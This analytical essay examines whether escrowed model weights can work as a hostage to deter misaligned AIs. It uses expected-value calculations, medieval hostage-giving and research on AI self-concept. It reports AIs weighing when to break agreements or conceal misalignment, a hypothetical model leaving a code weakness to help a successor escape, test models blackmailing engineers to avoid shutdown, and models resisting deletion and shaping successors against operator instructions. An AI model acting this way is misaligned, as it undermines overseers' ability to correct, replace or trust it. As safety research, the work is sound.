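*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) looked at models that repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, with nine runs per model and 54 in all. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs for every model, and did so from the first version. Other values were typical of particular models. But the shared values are very broad, so two AIs could both value honesty and still disagree completely about how much forest there should be.

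Close agreement doesn't guarantee a high f. An AI and its successor might agree about nearly everything and differ only over what counts as forest. If the old AI wants native woodland and the successor accepts any tree cover, the successor may plant eucalyptus on all the land. The old AI might count that as no forest at all, so f could be close to zero.

The AI may also not know exactly what it wants. Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs to be quite unsure what they would value after reflection, and thinks this would make them less sure that another AI would end up with the same values. The reader replies that an AI could be unsure where reflection would lead and still believe that misaligned AIs would all arrive at similar values, as some people believe about humans. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which builds on Redwood's proposal, adds that an AI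 may act on different goals when it gets different prompts or does different tasks. It would then be hard to say which of those goals a successor had to share.

### Is a small chance enough?

AI safety writers have disagreed over how likely a successor with similar goals must be before a misaligned AI will accept shutdown without confessing. In the case they discuss, the AI can confess its misalignment in return for some reward or say nothing. Its developers will probably change their methods if it confesses, but if it says nothing, they may use the same methods again and produce another AI with similar goals.

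One side holds that an AI with long-term goals needs only a small chance of a like-minded successor to accept shutdown. The other side replies that accepting death because of a very small chance would be extremely risky without a reliable mechanism to give later AIs the same values, and that the AI would do better to make a deal. The first side answers that the chance needn't be tiny. The AI can't be sure how training determines an AI's goals, so it might reasonably put the chance at 5%. It should then compare 5% of what a like-minded successor would be worth with the value of the deal's reward, multiplied by the chance that humans would deliver it.

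Suppose a successor would add 80 units of forest, so a 5% chance of one is worth 4 units. If the humans offer 6 units and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance they will keep their word, confession is worth 3 units and the AI stays silent. If they offer 20 units, confession is worth 10 and the AI takes the deal. So even a small chance of a successor can be enough to keep the AI silent when confession is worth little.

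An AI with its weights in escrow has a better option than relying on a successor, because it can survive by keeping its promise. A 5% chance of a perfect successor lowers L from 80 to 76, so the expected loss from a breach is still 68.4 units, far above the gain of 15. That chance would change the AI's decision only if the gain from a breach were between 68.4 and 72 units.

Both sides agree that reused training methods are a better reason than luck to expect a successor with similar goals. One participant points out that if similar training reliably leads to similar goals, an AI's goals are not a random draw from a huge range of possibilities, and training AIs to want what humans want may be easier than many people fear. Developers who could do that would have less need of hostages.

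The dispute also suggests how the hostage could deter the AI again, since a breach may reveal the AI's goals. If an AI breaks an agreement to plant trees in a forbidden region, its developers will have a good idea of what it wants, and they may make sure that the next model doesn't want it. Suppose this lowers p from 0.9 to 0.3, with f still at 1. Breaking the promise then has an expected value of about 62 units, and keeping it about 100. If the breach left p at 0.9, breaking the promise would be worth about 107 units and the AI would cheat.

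A successor with the same goals gives an AI a reason to break its promise only if the successor will still have those goals afterwards. The AI would have less reason to fear that its successor's goals would change if it could hide its motive, or if many different goals could explain why it broke the promise.

### Could the AI make its successor want the same thing?

If the AI can't rely on training to reproduce its goal, it might try to take part in the training. Salib thinks it would find passing on its goal about as hard as humans find giving an AI the goals they intend. He imagines a first AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips. It made them by bending metal and came to care about bending metal into clips for its own sake. It then trains a more capable AI with the same rewards. The new AI discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to care about casting.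 It makes more clips than the first AI did, but this is a disaster for the first AI, which wants bent metal.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a different goal that went along with the intended one in training. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

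Salib gives several reasons to expect that an AI will often learn a goal other than the rewarded one. Many goals correlate with the rewarded one during training, so an AI is likely to learn one of those first and then build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. And if an AI pursues the reward itself, it may cheat, and its developers will then probably discard it.

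The first AI's real goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. The AI can read the formula its developers used to reward it, but that formula isn't its goal. Until it can interpret the weights, it can't copy its real goal into a different model. Salib concludes that AIs may not want to improve themselves at all, because they would have the same reasons as humans to fear a more capable AI.

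Redwood Research also doubts that an early misaligned AI could give a successor its own goals. The developers failed to give that AI the goals they wanted, so it's unclear why the AI would do better with its successor, especially since it would have to work in secret and get less feedback. It also may not have had time to work out what it wants the successor to value.

But there is some evidence that models would try. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models influence over how their successors were built, and compared models that identified with different things, such as their weights, model family, goal or preferences. When a successor could carry on whatever the model identified with, the model made the successor its continuation about half the time, against the operator's instructions. It also usually tried to give the successor its own idea of what it was. This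 doesn't show that the model could have reliably passed on a goal, and a model's self-image isn't the same as its goals. Still, an AI with that much influence over its successor could have good reason to expect a higher f than chance alone would give.

Salib says in a footnote that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a more powerful system that was perfectly aligned with its highest priorities, but he doubts whether it could build one. He expects AIs to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor first, then become able to build better AIs, and only later learn how to align them. If he is right about that order, there will be a period when an AI knows that its successor may not share its goals but can't do much about it. Its weights would be most useful as a hostage during that period, and much less useful once it learned to pass on its goals.

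But a successor with different goals doesn't always leave L at 80. Humans may build it even if the old AI objects. If it overpowers the old AI and turns all the forest into solar farms, the old AI's survival makes no difference to the forest, and L is close to zero. If the old AI could hold it back, L might be well above 80. The old AI has to consider both whether a successor would continue its work and what the successor would do to that work.

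A successor with different goals might still make up the loss by returning a favour. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 leaves a weakness in some code so that GPT-8 can use it to escape, hoping that GPT-8 will share any power it gains. But GPT-8 may not exist when GPT-6 makes its choice, and once it has escaped it is free to give nothing in return. Some theories of rational choice imply that it would return the favour anyway, but Carlsmith thinks that people who rely on this assume too quickly that AIs could manage such agreements. Redwood Research also thinks an AI would usually do better to trade with humans, who are already there to negotiate with. An AI that expected something in return could count it towards f, but it probably wouldn't add much.

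### When both AIs would be at work

The formula L = 80(1 − pf) assumes that the successor adds nothing while the old AI is still running. But the successor might well have started work even if the old AI had kept running. In that case, L is the difference between what the two AIs would achieve together and what the successor would achieve alone.

Suppose the successor is certain to appear and has exactly the same goal. The world would have 20 units of forest with no AI, and either AI working alone would raise that to 100. The table shows how much the old AI's weights would be worth in different circumstances.

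| How the two AIs affect each other | Forest if the old weights survive | Forest if the holder destroys them | L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| There is only enough land for one AI's work | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The second AI speeds things up a little | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| There is enough land for both to work at full capacity | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| They get in each other's way | 90 | 100 | −10 |

If there is only enough land for one AI's work, the hostage is worthless. If there is enough for both, L is 80, the same as if there were no successor. The successor plants its 80 units either way, so it doesn't make up for the loss. Even when the second AI adds only 30 units, the expected loss from a breach is 27 units, more than the gain of 15.

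The third premise is therefore true in that a successor may achieve as much as the old AI would have, but misleading because the successor may still make up almost none of the loss. It makes up the loss if it takes over work that would otherwise go undone, but not if it would have been working beside the old AI anyway. Similarly, an employer with two equally good employees still loses something when one leaves, unless there was only ever enough work for one.

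Two AIs with the same goals might not work well together. Salib observes that corporations and governments often depart from the goals of the people in them, and that large groups of identical AIs might do the same. If the forest AIs duplicated each other's surveys and bid against each other for land, the old AI's survival would be worth less to it, and might even do harm.

A more ordinary reason the two might never work side by side is that, as Salib notes, people who develop a better model are likely to stop paying to run the old one. The old weights would then go into storage, where they would plant nothing. L would be very small for as long as the weights stayed there, even if the successor had no interest in forests.

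### Old weights as insurance

Stored weights could still matter to the AI if someone might run them again. The successor may have different goals than the old AI expected, or its goals may change after it takes over, and people can then bring the old AI back as long as its weights exist.

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might change its own final goals. It might adopt a goal so that others will trust it, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake and letting others check that it does. It might change its goals because others want it to, or because it has always wanted to become a different kind of agent. It might also drop part of its goals if that part takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. A successor could start with exactly the old AI's goals and lose some of them in one of these ways.

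Suppose the developers will bring in the successor next month whatever happens, and then put the old weights in storage. The old AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the successor will stop caring about forest. If it does, there is an even chance that someone will restart the old AI in time, which would save 60 units. As insurance, the weights are then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 units. With q at 0.9, the expected loss from a breach is 8.1 units, so the AI will cheat. If the chance of drift were 60%, the weights would be worth 18 units, the expected loss would be 16.2, and the AI would just about keep its promise.

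So the hostage is worth more to an AI that distrusts its successor. But saved weights help the AI only if somebody restarts the old model, and the people in charge would need a reason to. They might have one if they liked the successor's goals even less. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* guesses that humans would tend to prefer the values of earlier misaligned AIs to those of later ones, because the earlier ones might be more like ours. An AI could reasonably hope to be restarted if it wanted to restore forests and its successor wanted to cover the land with data centres, but not if it wanted something people hated.

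Insurance would be worth more to an AI that is unsure of its own values. Redwood Research mentions that such an AI might try to make its successor loyal to it, which would spare it from working out in advance exactly what the successor should want. But a loyal successor would have to find out what the old AI wanted, ideally by running the old AI and asking. If the holder had destroyed the weights, the successor could rely only on whatever instructions and records the old AI had left.

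## Heirs given as hostages, and rulers who risked them

Medieval lords sometimes faced a choice like the forest AI's. A lord who gave one son as a hostage might have others at home, and if the holder killed the hostage, another son could inherit the land and carry on the family name. The best-known lord to break his word in that position was John Marshal, an English baron. According to a poem about his family, he told a king that he could always make more sons.

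### The siege of Newbury

In 1152 King Stephen of England was fighting a long civil war against the supporters of his cousin Matilda, daughter of the previous king, Henry I. John Marshal had started on Stephen's side, and Stephen had rewarded him with the castle and town of Marlborough. But John had fought for Matilda since 1141, and he now held a castle at Newbury, in Berkshire. Stephen stopped to deal with Newbury on his way to attack Wallingford, a more important stronghold of Matilda's party.

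Stephen's army took the garrison by surprise. According to a medieval account, given in translation in *Newbury Castle* (Chadwick, 2014), the men inside had very little food, but their constable refused to surrender. Stephen promised a fortune to the first man to get in. His squires climbed the ditches and banks while the defenders threw down slabs of stone, sharpened stakes and heavy timbers, and the assault failed. Stephen swore to stay until he had taken the tower. The garrison then asked for a truce, and he gave them one day, which they used to tell John Marshal that they had nothing to live on.

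John wanted more time. Berkshire History's *The Siege of 'Newbury Castle'* repeats an account from a 1905 local history, in which John asked for time to consult Matilda and Stephen agreed on condition that John hand over one of his sons. In Friedman's version, John promised to surrender if no relieving army arrived within three days. Either way, the hostage was John's son William, who was about five years old.

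John used the time to fill the castle with men and supplies. When Stephen came back for it, John refused to hand it over. Some of Stephen's advisers wanted to hang John's son. When John heard this, he replied that he did not care about the child, because he still had the anvils and hammers to forge finer ones.

Most of what follows in the poem, printed with a translation in Twenty Trees' *Early Medieval Books, The History of William Marshal*, is about Stephen's failure to kill William. The king sent him to the gallows and, fearing an ambush, went along with a large escort. On the way, William saw the earl of Arundel holding a handsome crossbow bolt and asked for it. Stephen took the boy in his arms and carried him back to camp. The advisers next proposed to fling him into the castle from a stone-throwing machine, but William thought the sling was a swing, and Stephen ordered them to take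 him away from it.

Finally, one of Stephen's men showed William to the garrison and announced that the besiegers would put him on the shelter they were about to push up to the gate. The constable answered that the boy would then die, and the defenders hung a large millstone over the wall, ready to drop. William asked what game this was. Stephen laughed and promised that William would never die by his hand.

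The castle eventually fell. William stayed in Stephen's household until the two sides made peace in November 1153, on terms that left Stephen on the throne for life and made Matilda's son Henry his heir.

### How much of this to believe

The whole story depends on one poem, the *History of William Marshal*. The historian David Crouch explains in *The Marshal Family of Hamstead* that William's eldest son and executors commissioned it in 1224, and that a French poet called John finished it in 1226, more than seventy years after the siege. Crouch thinks the account of William's youth must come from anecdotes William told about himself. No other source mentions a castle at Newbury, and archaeologists who searched its traditional site found no evidence that it stood there.

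There are reasons to doubt that the father gave this reply. Chadwick points out in *Anvils and Hammers* that "marshal" was another word for a blacksmith, so the anvils and hammers are a pun on the family name. The poet was writing for the Marshals, who would have enjoyed hearing how their ancestor defied a king. Beachcombing (2012) compares the reply in *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* with an almost identical boast by Caterina Sforza, an Italian noblewoman who dared her enemies to kill her children because she could make more. Storytellers may have liked to give defiant parents this kind of line.

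The poem also suggests that the family cared about William. They sent a servant to Stephen's camp to keep an eye on William because they feared he would come to harm. Chadwick adds that a neglected child would hardly have been so confident among armed men. That evidence is weaker, because the account of William's confidence comes from the same flattering poem as the account of his father's callousness.

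Even if John did say it, he may not have meant it. A holder gains nothing by threatening a hostage the giver doesn't mind losing, so a father who loved his son had good reason to pretend he didn't. *'The Greatest Knight' is the true story of a medieval knight*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of a modern biography of William, suggests that John's indifference "might have been a bluff".

The historian Thomas Asbridge, who wrote that biography, still thinks John behaved unusually. Get History's *William Marshal* quotes his view that western Europeans commonly used their children as diplomatic hostages but did not commonly forsake a child for military advantage. Chadwick complains in a review of the same book that Asbridge takes the Newbury story too much at face value. But Asbridge's point about what was usual doesn't depend on John's famous reply, and it is a reason not to treat John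 as typical of fathers with several sons.

Accounts differ on how many older sons John had. Friedman and Berkshire History both call William his second son. Crouch calls him the fourth, after Gilbert and Walter, the sons of John's first wife, and another John, the eldest son of the second wife, Sibyl. William was the second son of the second marriage, which probably explains the confusion. His three older brothers were all alive in 1152, since they later agreed to their father's sale of some family land. Diarmaid MacCulloch suggests in *The Greatest Knight* (London Review of Books, 2015) that William may have counted as expendable for this reason.

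### Why a father might let a son go

If John Marshal mainly wanted an heir, William's death would have been a small loss to him, because he had three others. That would fit Friedman's view that Stephen overestimated William's value as a hostage.

But John may have valued William highly, even as a son no one could replace, and still thought the castle mattered more. Chadwick argues that if John had surrendered it, Stephen would have reached Wallingford several weeks earlier, and that the fall of Wallingford would probably have brought down Matilda's whole party.

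He may also have doubted that Stephen would carry out the threat. Get History notes that Stephen was known for leniency. In 1136, after the rebels in Exeter Castle surrendered, he let most of them go free and keep their property. Friedman adds that once John had broken his promise, Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William. If Stephen had been the sort of man to do so anyway, John might have been less willing to cheat him.

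So we can't infer from the breach how much John valued his son, or even that he valued him less than the castle. Suppose William's life was worth 100 to him and holding the castle was worth 30. If he thought breaking his promise would create a one in five chance that Stephen would hang the boy, his expected loss was 20, which is less than 30, so he would break it. If he thought the chance was one in two, his expected loss was 50 and he would keep it.

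Doubts like these were often reasonable. According to a summary of Adam Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), people in medieval Europe often broke agreements that hostages secured, but holders rarely executed the hostages. A father who knew this could give a son, break his word and expect to see the boy again, though he couldn't be sure of it. Weikert, surveying the scholarship on medieval hostages, notes that holders killed, starved and mutilated some hostages, and that others disappeared.

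### When the holder carried out the threat

King John of England was one of the holders who did kill hostages. Welsh rulers gave him hostages in 1211, and when they rose in a major revolt the next year, he had them hanged at Nottingham. The Magna Carta Project reports that one account puts the number at 28 and another at 32. In the same year, one of John's lieutenants hanged another Welsh hostage, Rhys ap Maelgwn, who was not yet seven, at Shrewsbury.

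The Welsh who rebelled in 1212 probably did not think King John was bluffing, since they had reason to believe that a revolt would put the hostages' lives at risk. In 1165 John's father, Henry II, had mutilated Welsh hostages of both sexes after a failed campaign, and blinded a son of Rhys, the ruler of Deheubarth. John himself had at least four Welsh hostages mutilated in 1211, and two of them died. Some of the rebels may have had no child at stake, but those who did apparently thought the revolt was worth the danger.

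Beachcombing reports that Diarmait Mac Murchada, king of Leinster in Ireland, was warned by his rival, the high king Ruaidrí Ua Conchobair, that he was risking his son's head, and that Ruaidrí later sent him the head. The Magna Carta Project dates the killings to 1170 and says that a grandson of Diarmait's was also killed. After the warning, Diarmait almost certainly knew the danger, although he may still have hoped that Ruaidrí would not carry out the threat.

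Fulk Paynel, a lord in Normandy, took a similar gamble. In April 1203, King John heard that Fulk and several other lords were thinking of deserting him. Fulk gave up his son as a hostage as a pledge of his loyalty, and four others gave hostages too. Before long, all the suspects except the earl of Chester had gone over to the king of France. Fulk had presumably decided that his position under the new ruler was worth the risk to his son. He may also have thought that John, who was losing his hold on Normandy, would gain little by harming the boy.

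John's reputation made his threats more believable, but it also made parents afraid to hand over their children. When he demanded hostages from his leading subjects in 1208, Matilda de Briouze refused, and is reported to have accused him of murdering his nephew Arthur, whom he should have kept in honourable custody. She seems to have feared that her children would be in danger even if the family kept its word. An escrow of weights would have the same problem if the holder had a record of destroying things it had promised to keep safe.

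### Spare heirs as successors

A spare heir can carry on a dynasty, much as a like-minded successor can carry on a goal. If a lord wants only to pass his lands down in his family, he doesn't mind which capable son inherits them. When the formula for the forest AI's loss is applied to the lord, p is the chance that another heir survives to take over, and f is how well that heir does it.

Holders tried to choose hostages who would be hard to replace. The Magna Carta Project found that King John preferred eldest legitimate sons, and that his officials sometimes checked who the hostages really were. In 1201 they noted that a man from Anjou had handed over a nephew when he should have given a son. Another man gave a daughter, to be held only until the king received his eldest son. The king sometimes took more than one child from the same father. He held three sons of the baron John of Monmouth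 at various times, and Ralph de Normanville, a former rebel who owed a large fine, gave up two sons. By these standards, Stephen made a poor bargain when he accepted a fourth son and left the three eldest with their father.

The preference for eldest sons suggests that fathers cared which son they lost, not just how many remained. An eldest son was usually closer to adulthood, which mattered when almost a third of children died young, and he might already have trained for years to succeed his father. An AI might similarly regret losing a successor that was ready to start work more than one that existed only as a plan.

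Spare heirs could also run out. William had three elder brothers. Gilbert died childless in 1166, Walter was probably dead by then, and John died in 1194, leaving only an illegitimate son. William, whom his father was supposedly ready to lose, became one of the most powerful men in England and ruled as regent for the young Henry III. He left five sons when he died in 1219, but all five were dead within thirty years and none had left a direct heir.

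If each of those sons had only an even chance of leaving an heir, and their chances were independent, the chance of all five failing would have been 1 in 32. But brothers face many of the same dangers. Two of William's sons died after accidents in knightly combat, which had brought the family its success. An AI's possible successors could also fail together. An AI that expects three later models to share its goal shouldn't count them as three separate chances when one change to the developer's training methods would give all of them a different goal.

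This makes the hostage worth more to the giver, but only if the giver notices the shared risk. In 1152 John Marshal had four living sons and could not have known that William would matter more than the others.

### What another heir cannot replace

A father may want an heir and also love the particular child he has given up. If the holder killed William, another son could inherit the land, and the father might take comfort in having three other boys at home, but he would still have lost William.

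Suppose a family with only one heir would lose 100 if he died, but a family with other sons would lose only 5, because they make up the other 95. A father with several sons who cares only about the family line therefore loses 5 if the hostage dies. A father who also loves the boy, and for whom his death would be as bad as losing another 60, loses 65. Now suppose that breaking his word would gain either father 30 and raise the chance of the boy's death by 0.9. The loving father keeps his promise because his expected loss of 58.5 is greater than the gain, while the other father breaks his because his expected loss is only 4.5.

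A holder could destroy a son's value as an heir without killing him. In about 1201, William the Lion, the king of Scots, ordered his men to blind and castrate the earl of Orkney's son and heir, whom the earl had given as a hostage. A father who thought only of the succession might have considered this almost as bad as an execution, but one who loved the boy, though horrified, would still have had a living son. The blinded son of Rhys of Deheubarth lived as a monk until 1239.

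An AI whose goals are only about the world has nothing like a father's love for his heir. If its goal is to produce a forest and a successor would produce the same one, it loses nothing it values when its weights are lost. An AI with preferences about itself would have something closer to a father's attachment.

This makes the history of hostages less encouraging for anyone who wants to bind an AI this way. Kings kept taking sons as hostages for centuries, which suggests that the practice worked often enough to be worthwhile. But it may have worked partly because parents loved their children, even those the family could spare. The father in the poem, who speaks of sons as things he can forge again, resembles the forest AI more than most real fathers do.

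### Where the comparison fails

An heir is a different person from the father who gives him up. If Stephen had hanged William, John Marshal would still have been alive to defend what he had gained, bring up his other sons and perhaps father more. An AI that pledges its own weights can't do any of this after the holder carries out the threat. It is more like a lord who stakes his own life and leaves a grown son to take over. Its successor would have to finish its work and protect whatever it had gained by breaking the agreement. An AI with an untested successor could therefore have much more to lose than John did.

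William could also affect his own fate. In the poem, he survives because Stephen can't bring himself to kill a child who wants to play with the weapons. A holder may hesitate to erase weights because they are valuable, but stored weights can't win his sympathy by how they behave. Attitudes to harming hostages had also begun to change by the end of the twelfth century, at least among the aristocracy. In 1207, when advisers told William Marshal to take hostages from his own men, he rejected the idea as shameful. If holders felt no such shame about deleting an AI, their threat would be easier to believe than Stephen's was.

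Another difference is that heirs need not want what their fathers want. In 1189, as Henry II lay dying at Chinon, he asked for a list of the people who had joined the king of France against him. In the account of his death that Twenty Trees translates, the first name on the list was his son John's. Five years later, William Marshal and his brother, also named John, were on opposite sides of another conflict. Crouch writes that when his brother died, William sent knights to escort the body to burial but went himself to join King Richard, whose enemies his brother had been helping.

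Being a hostage may change an heir's loyalties. King John held William Marshal's two eldest sons for a time, and the eldest later joined the barons who rebelled against the king, while his father stayed loyal. The History Jar's *Medieval hostages* suggests that the son's time as a hostage may have been part of the reason he rebelled.

A disloyal son can still continue a dynasty. Henry II's son John joined his father's enemies, but later became king and kept the crown in the family. By contrast, a successor that prefers car parks is no use to an AI that aims to preserve forests, however closely the two models are related.

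A dynasty, however, can find replacements only within the family. John Marshal could not have consoled himself for losing William by thinking that another baron had plenty of healthy sons. The forest AI could count on a rival company's model, or people who had never heard of it, to replace it.

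## AIs that care about their own continuation for its own sake

So far the forest AI has wanted nothing but forest. Suppose it also has a self-regarding preference, rather like a father's attachment to one particular son: it wants to go on existing whether or not that helps any trees to grow. Let s be the number of units of forest it would give up to avoid destruction. Then

L = 80(1 − pf) + s.

A perfect successor can reduce the first part of this sum to zero, but it does not change s unless the old AI counts the successor as itself. When p was 0.9 and f was 1, L was only 8 units, and the AI broke its promise for a gain of 15. With s added, the AI keeps its promise if s is more than about 8.7 units.

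A breach that secures the goal doesn't reduce s either. In the earlier example, the AI could permanently turn the world's farmland into forest, and losing its weights afterwards meant a loss of only 2 units. An AI that also wanted to survive would lose 2 + s. But it would gain so much from the breach that it would keep its word only if s exceeded 69 units, so a mild wish to survive wouldn't be enough.

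For the threat to work, keeping the promise must also keep the AI in existence. If its developers plan to erase it next month whatever it does, the holder is threatening to take away only a month of its existence.

### Where the preference could come from

Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Evolution gave animals motives related to food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. An AI can therefore lack a wish to survive, though some may have one. Bostrom allowed that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives.

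Language models learn from human writing, and most of the people who wrote it wanted to stay alive. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explain how human traits could get into a model. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next words in a vast number of documents. To do this well, it learns to simulate the people and fictional characters in them. Further training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to.

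The Assistant keeps some traits that nobody set out to give it. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Claude models also express distress when users keep asking for harmful material, though Marks and his colleagues know of nothing in the later training that would directly encourage this. A wish to go on living could arise in the same way. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, says that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. But the three researchers are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains, and the network that produces a character needn't share that character's wish to live.

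An AI might also learn to care about its own continuation from stories about AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up fictional tests in which models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Anthropic came to believe that the behaviour originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and "interested in self-preservation", according to a statement quoted in Gulf News (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The company thought its later training had made the problem neither worse nor better.

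But an AI that takes after a fictional villain might not value survival for its own sake. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, and it completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Like the original forest AI, a villain with that goal wants to survive only so that it can pursue the goal.

Later training could also strengthen the preference. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions a 2023 finding that models expressed a greater preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. It also warns that a model can choose to stay on in a test without any motive to preserve itself.

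*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving and then tested in 36 new scenarios, such as shutdown and replacement. In one, a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that it stay available through a migration to another system. It argued that the change was risky and would waste what it had learned about the user's problems, but an AI that valued survival only as a means to other goals could have made the same argument.

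Telling a model what it is may be enough to give it preferences about its own continuation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* describes work by James Chua and colleagues, who trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then showed new preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring, although the training had not covered those topics.

Developers could even create the preference on purpose. The essay *Model weight preservation* considers training models to want their weights kept, so that keeping them would give the models something they want. It asks why anyone would choose that preference over a wish that 2 + 2 should equal 4, which would be even easier to satisfy. One reason, for someone who wants a hostage, is that a holder can threaten to delete weights but not to change arithmetic. The essay suggests another possible reason, that a model's wish to have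 its weights kept might displace a more dangerous one, such as a wish never to be shut down.

### What would have to survive?

Even if an AI wants to survive, its weights may be worthless as a hostage, depending on what the AI thinks it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* tested this by training several versions of five openly available models, each on 1,200 short exchanges that described the model as one particular thing, such as its weights or the process now running. The exchanges expressed no wishes or value judgements.

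The researchers then asked each version to approve an update that would replace its weights and delete every copy of the old ones. In a separate question, they proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to another system, either an exact duplicate or an unrelated model. The replacement was always good enough for the job. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What the model learned to identify with | Refused to let every copy of its weights go | Accepted an exact duplicate in its place | Accepted an unrelated model in its place |
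|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its weights | 71% | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Its preferences | 23% | 84% | 13% |
| Its model family | 5% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 11% | 95% | 52% |
| Nothing in particular (no identity training) | 53% | 47% | 58% |

These are answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and the researchers trained each version only once. The comparison with the original models is also weak. The paper's summary reports that identifying with the weights raised refusals by 45 percentage points, but in its model-by-model results refusals rose by only 18 on average and fell in one model. Another of the original models gave a clear answer only 9 times out of 64. The gap between 71% and 5% is better evidence that what a model identifies with affects how it responds to deletion.

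If an AI identifies with its weights, deleting them ends its existence, so L is large whatever AI replaces it, provided no other copy exists. These models usually agreed to let their own copy be deleted if a duplicate was running elsewhere, so one hidden backup could make the weights useless as a hostage, even if the AI cared only about its weights.

Models may not care much about their exact weights unless someone trains them to. The same researchers asked the original models what they would carry over into a second deployment. On average, the models put their exact weights first in about 5% of answers, and three of the five put their current objectives first at least 89% of the time. The first deployment would have kept running, though, so they weren't choosing what to save from destruction. In *Model weight preservation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also said they would rather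 have their weights modified than kept exactly as they were.

That author lists four ways in which keeping an AI's weights might matter. It could help the AI survive or give it something it wants, and either of these might improve the AI's welfare or make it less likely to misbehave. For the weights to work as a hostage, the AI only has to want them kept or believe that its survival depends on them.

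The author doubts that stored weights are enough for survival. If someone preserved your DNA and later used it to create people who led flourishing lives, you wouldn't expect to wake up as one of them. Weights, unlike DNA, encode psychology, but the author argues that you wouldn't survive even through a stranger in a distant galaxy who happened to share both your DNA and your psychology. An AI that accepted this argument might fear death and still see no point in having its weights stored. It would object to their deletion only if keeping its promise would let it continue running, since it needs the weights to run.

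An AI might care instead about the **process** running now, with its particular memories and conversation. In the experiment, models that identified with their process usually refused to be replaced, even by an exact duplicate. If the holder wipes the machines that run the AI, the process stops, so the AI loses what it values.

But most of these processes are short. The process that made the agreement may have ended long before another is tempted to break it, and the second may have only an hour left. According to the essay, Anthropic's testers noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed sadness about conversations ending, and a sense that the conversational instance dies. Threatening to delete the weights wouldn't deter such an AI much if it already expects to die when the conversation ends. It also isn't always clear what counts as one process. Several computers may handle successive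 parts of a single conversation, and each may be serving many other users. The weights would work best as a hostage for an AI that ran as one continuous process for as long as the agreement lasted.

A **character** can outlive the weights that produce it, because developers who like how a model behaves may train the next one to behave similarly. Deleting the old weights destroys the character only if no other weights produce anything close enough to it. Models that identified with their preferences, the nearest thing to a character in the experiment, refused deletion much less often than those that identified with their weights.

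A model's idea of which character it is may also be easy to change. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), some models were told that they were a different company's model. The more firmly a model believed that it was Claude, the more it favoured Claude, even though it was wrong. The paper notes that the models may have already preferred Claude and accepted the name more readily for that reason. If an AI's attachment follows its name, deleting its weights may be only a small loss to it as long as another model has the same name.

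An AI that identifies with a whole line of models loses least when one member is deleted. In the experiment, models that identified with their family almost always agreed to the deletion of their own weights, but 82% of their answers rejected a plan to end the series and delete all its other members. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca, 2026) reports a similar result from tests of 23 models, which were less biased against their replacement when the researchers presented it as a continuation of the model itself.

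For this kind of AI, any later model in its line counts as a continuation, even one with different goals. If the forest AI identified with its line and the next model's goal was car parks, s would be close to zero, but the AI would still lose the 80 units of forest. A rival company's model with forests as its goal would make up for the lost forest but not for the end of the line.

An AI might also change its mind about what it is. *Model weight preservation* discusses the philosopher Mark Johnston's view that what we identify with partly determines what it takes for us to survive. It gives the example of AI soldiers who expect the enemy to destroy them, and who improve their chances of survival by coming to identify with the enemy's models. Similarly, an AI with its weights in escrow could identify with those weights when it made the agreement and then, when it saw a chance to cheat, decide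 that it would live on in its successors.

An AI that wants these particular weights kept has a reason not to change that goal, which is another case of goal-content integrity: after the change, it would have less reason to protect them. The risk of such a change is greater with an AI that wants to survive but hasn't settled what survival means.

### What developers have promised and models have said

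Weights are a poor hostage if the AI expects to lose them when it retires, so it matters what developers do with old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

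The company gave several reasons. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Some users were fond of old models, which researchers could still learn from. Most speculatively, the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

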